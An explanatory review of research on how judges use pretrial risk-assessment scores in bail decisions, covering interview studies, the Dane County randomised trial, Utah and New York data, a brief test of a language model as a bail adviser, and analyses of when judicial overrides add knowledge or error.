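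Surveys of judges are hard to interpret because a judge's decision can match a tool's recommendation without relying on it. In a 2019 national survey cited in sociologist Sino Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Only 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, so some judges may have followed advice they doubted.

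In 2022 and 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Most hearings began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When judges went against the score, they habitually said they were doing so "despite" the score and briefly assessed the case.

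One judge said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score, but found scores most useful when he had no time to read the rest of the file. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores, because she learned little new from a middle one. Her approach makes some sense, since a score near the average barely changes the best estimate of risk. Relying more on the score when short of time is harder to defend, because time pressure does not make the score more accurate, though the first judge may have had nothing better to go on.

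A judge in DeMichele and colleagues' study guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The researchers did not check these figures. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, lay participants using a risk tool did worse than the tool did alone, so combining a judge with a tool may not improve on the tool.

In interviews, judges can give reasons that don't appear in court records. But people do not always know why they made a decision, and judges may prefer to give reasons that sound respectable, so researchers need to check each reason against what judges do.

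### Fear of blame

A judge in Esthappan's study said her worst nightmare was releasing someone who then hurt another person. Judges in one county had a name for wanting to avoid decisions that would appear in the next day's newspaper. They faced no similar scrutiny for jailing someone who would have complied if released.

If judges depart from the advice because they fear blame, they should depart mostly towards stricter conditions, and do so more often when the public is paying attention. Judges in New York City often rejected the assessment's advice to release people without payment, which fits the first prediction. Esthappan cites support for the second from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges departed towards harsher conditions more often after events such as the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime while on release. New information is an unlikely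 explanation, because such an arrest reveals almost nothing about the next defendant's risk.

Elections may contribute less than publicity to worries about how the public would view risk scores. Judges stood for re-election in two of the four counties Esthappan studied, but these worries seemed stronger in the other two, where bail reform had become a political dispute.

A score can also protect a judge from blame. One judge admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that went against the wishes of a victim who wanted the defendant locked up. Albright thinks Kentucky's recommendations protected judges in the same way. Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify punitive decisions, but this judge used them to resist demands for punishment. The study did not measure how often judges used scores in each way, so it cannot show whether scores made the courts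 harsher overall.

Judges sometimes ignore a high score, and fear of blame does not explain why. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack. His long criminal record gave him a high score, and pretrial staff advised the strictest conditions if she released him. She rejected the advice, even though the high score would have made her decision look worse if he had gone on to commit a serious crime.

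### Facts the tool leaves out

Judge Garcia thought the man's record made him seem more dangerous than he was. Judges in both interview studies also listed facts that could mean a score was too low, including weapons, juvenile records and a victim's statement. In domestic violence cases, some judges wanted the police report and a separate assessment of the danger to the victim. These facts can be relevant, but the PSA leaves most of them out.

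Judge Garcia told Esthappan in an interview that risk scores overlook extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual. Several months later, Esthappan saw her act on this view in one case. The judge had just decided six cases in 30 minutes, using much the same script for each. In the seventh, the defendant faced a felony battery charge involving a gun with an extended magazine. The public defender was arguing for release because of the low score when the judge interrupted and ordered detention, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

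Some reasons of this kind concern factors the tool already includes. Judges told DeMichele and colleagues that they looked at criminal history, earlier violence and repeated missed hearings, all of which add points to a PSA score, so these judges risk counting them twice. The PSA accounts for only part of the seriousness of the charge. It counts whether the current offence is violent, but doesn't distinguish between a gun with an extended magazine and one without.

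The judges in these studies disagree about what should count against a defendant. Better prediction would not settle that, and adding more facts to the tool would not necessarily satisfy them. One judge in Esthappan's study worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment and unfinished schooling, which are more common in some groups but do not necessarily make a person dangerous. A judge in DeMichele and colleagues' study welcomed the PSA partly because her court no longer considered employment or community ties. She said the old criteria had put the city's 2,500 homeless people at a disadvantage. Other judges in the same study missed having housing and community ties in the assessment.

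Sometimes a judge accepts the prediction but not the recommendation. People repeatedly charged with public nuisance offences often miss court, so the PSA gives them high scores and the local table advises against release. One judge thought jailing these defendants was counterproductive, a view she could hold even if she expected them to miss court. She wanted other options at the hearing.

### Prosecutors' requests

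Judges may also be following the prosecutor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Dhami and Ayton (2001) found that a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants in an experiment. In 2003, Dhami found similar results in the records of two British courts.

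If American judges still decide this way, even an accurate score could have little influence, because the judge in effect looks no further than the prosecutor's request. But a close match between requests and decisions does not prove that the requests influence judges. Prosecutors know the same charges and criminal record as the judge, and may ask only for what they expect the judge to grant. The 1975 study is also much older than today's risk tools.

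Risk scores can also affect bail decisions through prosecutors. Courts that adopt the PSA generally share the results with both lawyers as well as the judge. Suppose a prosecutor drops a request for cash bail because of a low score, and the judge agrees to release the defendant. The score changed the outcome even if the judge ignored it. A study based only on judges' accounts of how they use scores would miss this effect.

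The two interview studies give little direct evidence about how risk scores affect prosecutors' requests. Judges in Esthappan's study did not rely on prosecutors for complete information, and one prepared carefully for that reason. A court could learn more by recording the prosecutor's request before and after the prosecutor sees the score.

### Local habit

A court's existing practices also affect how judges respond to a new tool. DeMichele and colleagues report that judges in cities that had used another tool before the PSA had learned to associate certain facts with risk and found it disorienting to lose them. Some judges doubted that a factor that predicted behaviour elsewhere would do so locally, and wanted the tool tested on their own court's cases. That request is reasonable because accuracy varies so much between places.

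Relationships within the court may affect how judges use risk scores as much as the tool does. In Esthappan's study, judges in the southern county knew few of the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and were more sceptical of the scores than judges in the other three counties. But the counties used different tools, which could explain the scepticism instead. Esthappan also cites earlier fieldwork in a southern court where judges saw risk scores as a way of monitoring them and effectively ignored the scores.

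Judges in Virginia use the same tool under the same state law, yet Garrett and Monahan found very large differences between judges in sentencing data. They also surveyed judges about risk assessment and found their attitudes sharply divided. The differences therefore can't come only from the tool's design, and may reflect local custom, each judge's own views or the alternatives to prison available nearby.

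Habit is the most natural explanation for why the effects faded. Judges can depart from a tool's advice because of facts it leaves out, but those facts are the same in its third month as in its first, so they don't explain why judges begin to depart from the advice more often. Fear of blame could grow as judges learn of released people who failed, which may have happened over several years in Kentucky. It is a less convincing explanation in Travis County, where the effects disappeared within two months, leaving little time for serious failures to come to light.

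Attention and support can fade faster than judges turn over. Esthappan notes that the use of risk assessments in Kentucky declined as the administration's initial support weakened. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that regular meetings about the PSA had helped, and that people who did not attend were harder to persuade. New judges also rotate through first appearance courts and may never have had the original training. This turnover is too slow to explain a two-month decline, but it could help explain one that lasted years. None of these studies tested whether repeated training sustains the effect. A county could test this by giving refresher sessions to randomly chosen judges at different times and checking whether their decisions move back towards the advice after each session.

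## The Dane County trial: do scores improve decisions?

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after studies described above, because chance determines which cases come with a score. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write that, to their knowledge, it is the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

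### How the trial worked

A court clerk gave each new case the next number in a sequence. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the defendant's PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and the release recommendation from the county's decision-making framework (DMF). If it was odd, the judge decided without a printout. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

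Judges in both groups read the police officer's sworn account and heard from the lawyers as usual. The trial therefore compares decisions made with the ordinary information to decisions made with the same information and a printout. The lawyers also had access to the printout in the even-numbered cases, so the results include any effect it had on what they asked for.

Greiner and colleagues list other reforms under way in Dane County at the time: faster first appearances, more text-message reminders of court dates, less drug testing and more citations in place of arrests. These affected odd and even cases alike, so they cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

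### Errors that court records do not show

A court can observe how a defendant behaves on a signature bond only if a judge grants one. This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that it arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. As a result, nobody can count the unnecessary cash bonds.

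The failure rate among released people is a poor substitute because a judge can lower it by releasing fewer people. Researchers can also estimate the missing outcomes, but the answer then depends on the method. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) reports that automated bail models consistently behaved differently depending on how the missing outcomes were filled in.

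*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can measure the change in errors without filling in unobserved outcomes. In this analysis, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then fails to comply, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have complied on a signature bond.

False negatives appear in the court's records. False positives do not, but everyone who would comply on a signature bond either received one or is a false positive. Therefore

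false positives = everyone who would comply − those who complied on a signature bond.

Nobody knows how many people would comply. But because chance assigned the cases, the share is the same in both groups, apart from random variation. When one group's equation is subtracted from the other's, the unknown quantity cancels:

change in false positives = compliers on signature bonds without the printout − compliers on signature bonds with it.

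In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 hearings.

| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then failed (false negatives) | 200 | 180 |
| Signature bond, then complied | 550 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| False positives if 700 people would comply | 150 | 130 |
| False positives if 650 people would comply | 100 | 80 |

Per 1,000 hearings, the printout prevents 20 false positives, whether 700 or 650 people would comply. It also prevents 20 false negatives, so judges make 40 fewer errors. The trial can therefore show whether the printout helps judges. It cannot show how good their decisions are, because errors could have fallen from 350 to 310 or from 300 to 260.

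To give the two kinds of error different weights, let ℓ be the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. The change in total cost is then

change in false negatives + ℓ × change in false positives.

When ℓ is 1, this is the change in the misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would be false if a judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result. A bigger problem may be that the printout also recommended a level of supervision, which the analysis leaves out. If judges who saw it ordered more office visits for people on signature bonds, and the visits helped them get to court, more people in that group would comply and the unknown quantity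 would no longer cancel.

### More agreement without clearly better decisions

The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the first year of the trial. An earlier version with the same title, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the number of cases in which judges agreed with the recommendation.

| Recommendation and decision | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
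|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Recommendation cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Recommendation signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they received the printout and in 69.9% when they did not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. But most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout. Even a judge who set cash bail in a random quarter of cases would have agreed with the recommendation about 57% of the time.

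Judges followed the recommendation more often when they had the printout. When the recommendation was a signature bond, 89% of defendants received one with the printout and 85% without it. When the recommendation was cash bail, 52% received cash bail with the printout and 43% without it. These differences almost cancelled out, and about three-quarters of defendants in each group received a signature bond.

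Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied considerably less when judges had the printout. A court may value this consistency for its own sake, since similar defendants should not receive very different bail, but consistent decisions can still be wrong.

The 2022 analysis by Imai and colleagues gives counts for estimating whether decisions became more accurate, with new criminal activity (NCA) as the outcome.

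| | Without printout | With printout | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 |

False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, and the overall misclassification rate fell by about 1.7 points. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from a 9-point decrease in the error rate to a 5.5-point increase, so chance could easily explain the difference.

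Ben-Michael and colleagues later used updated outcomes and adjusted for differences between defendants. They found no significant change in the misclassification rate, false negatives or false positives for any of the three outcomes the PSA predicts. They call their estimates relatively precise, but an interval as wide as the simple one above would include a benefit or harm large enough to matter to a court. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present it as an illustration of their method. The analysis gives no evidence that the printout improved decisions, but does not rule out an improvement.

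They also looked for the kinds of cases in which the printout would help most. The rule their method produced was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both failure to appear (FTA) and NCA. This rule would have reduced the misclassification rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the printout.

### If the PSA decided alone

Judges made the decision in every case in the trial, but staff calculated the PSA's recommendation even when the judge did not see it. Researchers can therefore partly work out what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation.

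Only the cases in which the judge and the recommendation disagreed matter. In the group without the printout, the judge granted a signature bond in 195 cases where the recommendation was cash bail, and court records show how these people behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond, so how these people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers can still set limits by assuming first that all 89 would have complied and then that none would have.

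If 30% of the 195 were arrested again, about the rate among all those with signature bonds in this group, then 137 complied, and each would be a false positive for the PSA. The judges made between 0 and 89 false positives among the 89. The PSA would therefore produce between 48 and 137 more false positives than the judges, a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. It would also avoid 58 false negatives among the 195 but could add up to 89 new ones, so it could raise or lower the total number of false negatives.

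The actual estimates follow the same pattern. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than judges did, but the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The PSA's overall misclassification rate was clearly higher than the judges' only for new violent criminal activity (NVCA).

Which decision-maker is better therefore depends on ℓ, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. The table gives the lowest values of ℓ at which the data favour the judges. The values for FTA and NVCA come from the 2024 version, and the value for NCA comes from the 2025 version.

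| Outcome | Judges preferred if ℓ is at least |
|---|---|
| FTA | 1.63 |
| NCA | 1.78 |
| NVCA | 0.35 |

Below these values, the data do not favour either judges or the PSA alone. The researchers tested values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better. A court that considers a missed hearing as bad as unnecessary cash bail (ℓ = 1) falls in the unclear range, as does a judge who considers a false negative four times as bad (ℓ = 0.25), even if the outcome is violence. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing judges with the PSA gives worse results, but this is firmly established only for people who give fairly high weight to avoiding unnecessary cash bail.

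Their test for violence also disadvantages the PSA. The DMF recommendation combines three risks and was cash bail in about 36% of cases, but only about 5% of defendants were arrested for violence. A defendant whose recommendation is cash bail because of many missed hearings counts as a false positive in this test unless they would also commit a violent crime. The test for FTA is the fairest, because Wisconsin law at the time allowed judges to set cash bail only to make defendants return to court.

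The results also depend on Dane County's DMF. A county with a more lenient table could produce fewer false positives from the same PSA scores. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that this table was too strict than that the scores are uninformative. Research on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 had suggested that algorithms could improve bail decisions.

### Language models as bail advisers

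Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same method to test Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and gave it the facts the PSA uses. The prompt instructed it to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to set cash bail if the risk of a missed hearing, a new crime or a violent crime was too high. The model had to give a yes-or-no decision with an explanation.

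Llama 3 would also have set unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges did for all three outcomes, with no clear reduction in false negatives.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. The researchers tested one model, now two years old, with one prompt. The prompt did not say how common failure was or how to weigh the two errors, so it left "too high" undefined. A different instruction might have made the model more lenient. The model was also given only the facts behind the PSA, whereas the judges could read the police account and hear the lawyers. A language model might be expected to add something to a points table by reading documents like the police account.

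More recent studies of language models and bail mostly test whether a model can predict the outcome, rather than whether it improves judges' decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* describes work in India that uses language models to predict bail outcomes, in some cases after the model retrieves related documents. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tests models that process both images and text by giving them mugshots paired with case reports and asking whether the accused person can get bail. A model that perfectly predicted judges' decisions would also reproduce their mistakes, so accurate predictions would not show that the model could help judges decide better.

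### The final results

In January 2024 the laboratory summarised its findings from the whole trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, confirm that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For defendants at NCA level 5, the second highest, it had these effects:

| Decision at NCA level 5 | Without printout | With printout |
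|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Most of the people who lost a signature bond therefore faced a fairly small cash bond, which some could presumably pay.

The changes in bail had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Across all NCA levels, police arrested or cited defendants for a new offence in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The two groups of cases also did not differ significantly in missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues conclude that the printout brought none of the improvements the county had hoped for, but did no harm.

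These results are more reliable than the interim ones, but they cannot rule out small effects. If 1,891 cases were about 40% of the total, the full trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, a difference of less than about 2.5 percentage points in the arrest rate could easily be due to chance.

A printout that changes few decisions can have only a small effect on arrests. If it changes bail for 6 in 100 defendants, the arrest rate would move by at most 6 percentage points, even if every change altered whether the defendant was arrested. The real effect would be much smaller because some defendants receive stricter bail and others more lenient bail. The trial might have found no difference for this reason alone.

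### Weak scores or weak bail

Danser and colleagues offer two other explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest FTA level to the highest. In the New Mexico felony cases described earlier, that share rose from 10% to 51.5%.

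But the Dane County figures probably understate how well the PSA predicted failures. Judges set cash bail more often for people with high scores, and those who could not pay had less time outside jail in which to miss a hearing. Judges may also have released the high-scoring defendants who, for other reasons, seemed most reliable. Both would lower the failure rate at the highest score levels. The comparison also cannot show whether judges learned anything new from the printout, since they already had the charges and usually heard about the criminal record.

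The second explanation is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. For example, Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would fail on a signature bond but comply with a low cash bond, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

If this is right, no risk tool could have achieved much by improving bail decisions. Cash bail would prevent a failure by only 50 of every 1,000 defendants. Judges who gave it to a random quarter of defendants would include about 12 of those 50, and judges following a perfect tool would include them all. Better targeting could therefore reduce the failure rate by at most about 4 percentage points.

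The 5% figure is less certain than the trial's main results because researchers can't observe the same person under both kinds of bail. They have to compare people who received different decisions, and judges may have set cash bail for those who seemed riskier for reasons missing from the data. Such people would fail more often whatever the judge did, which would make cash bail look less effective than it is. Imai and colleagues did not have everything the judges had heard, so in their 2022 analysis they checked how much these hidden differences could affect their estimates. The 5% figure also assumes that cash bail makes no one more likely to fail, though it might if, for example, a few days in jail caused someone to lose a job.

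*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, explains what this means for risk tools. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, but a judge also needs to know how much cash bail would change that. Suppose one defendant has a 60% risk of missing court on a signature bond and 58% with cash bail, while another has risks of 30% and 10%. A risk score rates the first defendant as higher risk, but cash bail would prevent ten times as many missed hearings among people like the second.

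Imai, Shin and colleagues propose that tools should estimate how a defendant would behave under each possible decision, and they call the result a triage score. They explain how to evaluate decisions this way but do not build such a score for judges. That would require reliable estimates of the effect of bail, which are much harder to obtain than failure rates.

The same point weakens the misclassification rate as a measure of good decisions, because the rate counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have failed on a signature bond, even if that person also fails after paying. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that accounting for both outcomes would generally require stronger assumptions. If bail affects only 5% of people, many of the decisions they count as correct did not prevent a failure.

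### One county and a few judges

The trial covered one county and only a few judges, so its results may partly reflect those judges' habits. The judges already granted signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases, so there was less unnecessary cash bail to eliminate than in a stricter court.

The same judges also decided cases with and without the printout. A judge who sees in half of all cases that a pending charge adds points may start to pay more attention to pending charges in the other half. The PSA would then affect decisions in the group without printouts too, and the trial would underestimate its effect. Dane County also began giving judges the PSA a month before the trial, so they already had some experience with it when the trial started.

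Ben-Michael and colleagues assume there was no such carry-over. To make this assumption more plausible, they analyze only each person's first arrest in the study, and they cite a check on the earlier data that is consistent with it. Excluding later arrests keeps a judge's memory of a defendant's earlier score from affecting the results, but judges could still learn general lessons from the printouts.

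A trial can reduce this problem by assigning judges instead of cases, as the Philadelphia experiment on bail guidelines did in the 1980s. But such a trial needs many judges, because a few strict ones in the same group could distort the result.

### Utah

The laboratory has run similar trials elsewhere and told Dane County that it would report the combined results. *Triage Score* includes data from Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties in Utah. It covers 9,855 first arrests. Each defendant, rather than each case, was assigned to a group with or without the PSA.

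Utah's judges made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or lawyers. The file contained the charges and the police officer's account, and judges could search criminal records online. They were also much stricter than Dane County's judges. Without the PSA, they released only 18.3% of defendants without cash bail, although that was the recommendation in 66% of cases. With the PSA, they released 23.6% this way.

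The published percentages allow the same calculation as for Dane County, with any arrest or citation for a jailable offence within two years as the outcome.

| Share of all defendants | Without PSA | With PSA | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, then arrested | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.8 |
| Released without cash bail, not arrested | 16.1% | 20.6% | +4.5 |

For every 1,000 defendants, the PSA led to about 8 more false negatives and 45 fewer false positives. If the two errors are equally bad, this is a clear improvement, with about 36 fewer errors per 1,000 defendants (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 53). It remains an improvement unless a false negative is more than about five times as bad as a false positive. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

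The improvement seems to come from greater leniency rather than from better judgments about who is dangerous. The PSA led judges to release about 53 more people per 1,000 without cash bail. About 8 of these, or 16%, were arrested again, roughly the rate among all defendants in the group without the PSA. With numbers this small, the true rate among the additional people could be quite different. But on these figures, judges might have reduced errors by about as much by releasing the same number of additional people at random.

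## When a judge's override adds knowledge and when it adds error

As with the Utah results, we need to separate leniency from accuracy when we assess overrides. Some judges depart from a recommendation because they accept more or less risk than the people who wrote it, which is not a prediction error. Others depart because they think the tool has misjudged the defendant, and they may be right or wrong.

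### Private information and noise

Private information means relevant facts that the judge has and the tool lacks. Suppose a defence lawyer shows the judge a letter from a residential drug clinic that has a bed for her client and drives its patients to court. The PSA has no factor for this, but the bed and the transport plausibly lower the chance of a missed hearing. Noise means cues that influence the judge but do not predict what the defendant will do. If the same client yawns during the hearing, the judge may mistake tiredness from a night in a cell for indifference.

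Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference in two lines:

tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts that both the judge and the tool have, U for relevant facts that only the judge has, and ε for noise. The functions f and g also differ, because a judge may give a pending charge more or less weight than the tool does. An override can therefore be wrong even if the judge ignores every irrelevant cue.

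The examples of U are remorse and a gang tattoo, and the examples of ε include demeanour and fatigue. But a judge recognises remorse largely from demeanour, so the same observation could count as either U or ε. Whether a cue is informative depends on how defendants with and without it behave after release, which a judge cannot work out during a hearing.

### A simulated gain in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of what better predictions could achieve. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on New York City bail cases. A decision tree splits defendants into groups with a series of questions, such as their age and then their number of earlier arrests. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

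Court records don't show whether people kept in jail would have failed if released, so the researchers needed a way to compare the algorithm with judges without those outcomes. They relied on cases reaching judges almost at random, which means a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 fail, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail. The algorithm picks out the 10 people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If 5 of those 10 failed, jailing all 10 would have left 80 released people and 9 failures, compared with the strict judge's 12. Court records contain every outcome needed for this comparison because it uses only the outcomes of people who were released.

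In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could not have both reductions at once. If judges jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of those released failed, the algorithm could keep 300 people in jail and cut failures to about 75, or keep failures at 100 and jail about 174 people.

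The simulation's main measure is failure to appear rather than crime. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the city's judges likewise base release decisions on the chance that a defendant will miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues also report reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

The simulation's most important assumption is that the ranking decides every case, but real judges can override it. If the ranking decided only a random half of the cases and judges decided the rest as before, the 24.7% reduction would shrink to about 12%. The simulation also has to estimate how people whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that are not in the records, in which case the estimate would understate the risk of releasing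 them. The two-judge comparison avoids this problem, but it can only test which additional people to jail.

### Mistakes that a judge's preferences cannot explain

When an algorithm outperforms judges on missed hearings, the judges may have predicted badly, or they may have cared about something else. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out conditions under which researchers can tell a mistaken prediction from an unusual preference.

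If a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 45% then miss court, and jails another group of whom at most 30% would have done so, no single risk cut-off can explain both decisions. Information only the judge had cannot explain them either, because these are the rates among the people the judge chose to release and to jail after hearing everything. The judge must have misjudged the risk in at least one group, unless the judge had a reason to tolerate more risk in the first, such as a belief that jail does more harm to teenagers. This comparison therefore reveals error only if researchers can assume that certain characteristics matter to the judge solely as signs of risk.

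For New York City's judges, the test gives an estimate that "at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes", as Courthouse News quotes Rambachan. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly and still make choices that some cut-off would justify.

### Comparing overrides at the same release rate

The New York research compares judges with an algorithm they never saw, while *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw a tool's advice and could override it. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with a recommendation and scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear (FTA) and new criminal activity (NCA). An NCA score of 6 led to a recommendation to detain, which judges received in about 16% of cases. They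 released 54% of these defendants anyway, and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

A lenient judge will usually see more failures than a strict one simply because more people are free to fail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = failure rate among people the judge released − failure rate if the tool had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores

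If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 fail, the failure rate is 17.5%. If 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would fail, releasing those 80 instead would give a rate of 15%, so the judge's choices add 2.5 percentage points. A judge who follows the tool's ranking but uses a different cut-off adds zero, because the comparison is between groups of the same size.

The tool's failure rate includes people whom judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues have to estimate it. They again rely on the nearly random assignment of cases. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80% and sees 12% fail, while another releases 90% and sees 13% fail. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. The researchers draw such lines through the results of all 62 judges, at a range of scores.

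Judges' discretion raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which amounts to about 300 more offences or missed hearings a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same pattern.

The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the tool is more secure than the estimate that 69% do worse than chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the first starts at 78%, and under a more cautious method that relied less on the straight lines, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The interval for the second runs from about 41% to 97%, so the claim that most judges do worse than chance could easily be wrong.

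Another reason for caution is the study's estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have failed if judges had released everyone, which is lower than the 15.9% who failed among those they did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of the detained people would have failed, which would mean judges were detaining the safer defendants. That is possible, but a line fitted to 62 judges is weak evidence for it. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate among detained people could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

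Differences in what judges were trying to prevent do not seem to explain the results. The share of judges who did worse than the tool was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each failure by its cost to society. Luck does not fully explain the results either, since a judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

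### What separated the better judges

About 10% of the judges did better than the tool. The data are too noisy to identify them with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues put judges in a "low-skill" group if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and everyone else in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group therefore includes judges who probably did somewhat worse than the tool. Even so, the group as a whole reduced the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5.

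The better judges did not override less often. They were no more experienced and did not differ detectably in gender, race, party, legal training or past work as prosecutors. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result was barely statistically significant and could be due to chance, given how many characteristics were tested.

Both groups also treated the recorded facts in much the same way. They released similar shares of defendants at every score, and both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than others with the same score. The researchers then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. Such a model captures how judges usually respond to those facts but leaves out private information and random variation. The low-skill judges did worse than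 the model of their own decisions, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came mostly from something other than the facts the tool counted.

Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing began, from a report that included details the tool did not use. Their responses to these details give some idea of how low-skill judges differed from the others. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor noted by pretrial staff, such as a threat to the community, although these facts did predict failure.

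A clearer case of noise is the reaction mentioned earlier, in which judges became harsher after another defendant, usually one released by a different judge, was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, and failure rates among released defendants barely changed.

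The two groups also chose different conditions. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. High-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. Angelova and colleagues read this as further evidence about who uses private information well, but their measure of skill may partly reflect a better choice of conditions. If supervision or treatment helps people get to court, a judge who orders more of it will have fewer failures without being any better at predicting them.

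In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better-performing group gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race, when deciding whether to set financial conditions. This fits the court records, but 28 judges are too few for much confidence.

### Judges who follow the advice more often

A study from the research organisation RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), compares judges by how often they follow advice to release defendants. Of the judges studied, 15% followed such advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The frequent followers released more than three times as many defendants as the infrequent followers, but the recidivism rate among defendants assigned to them was no different.

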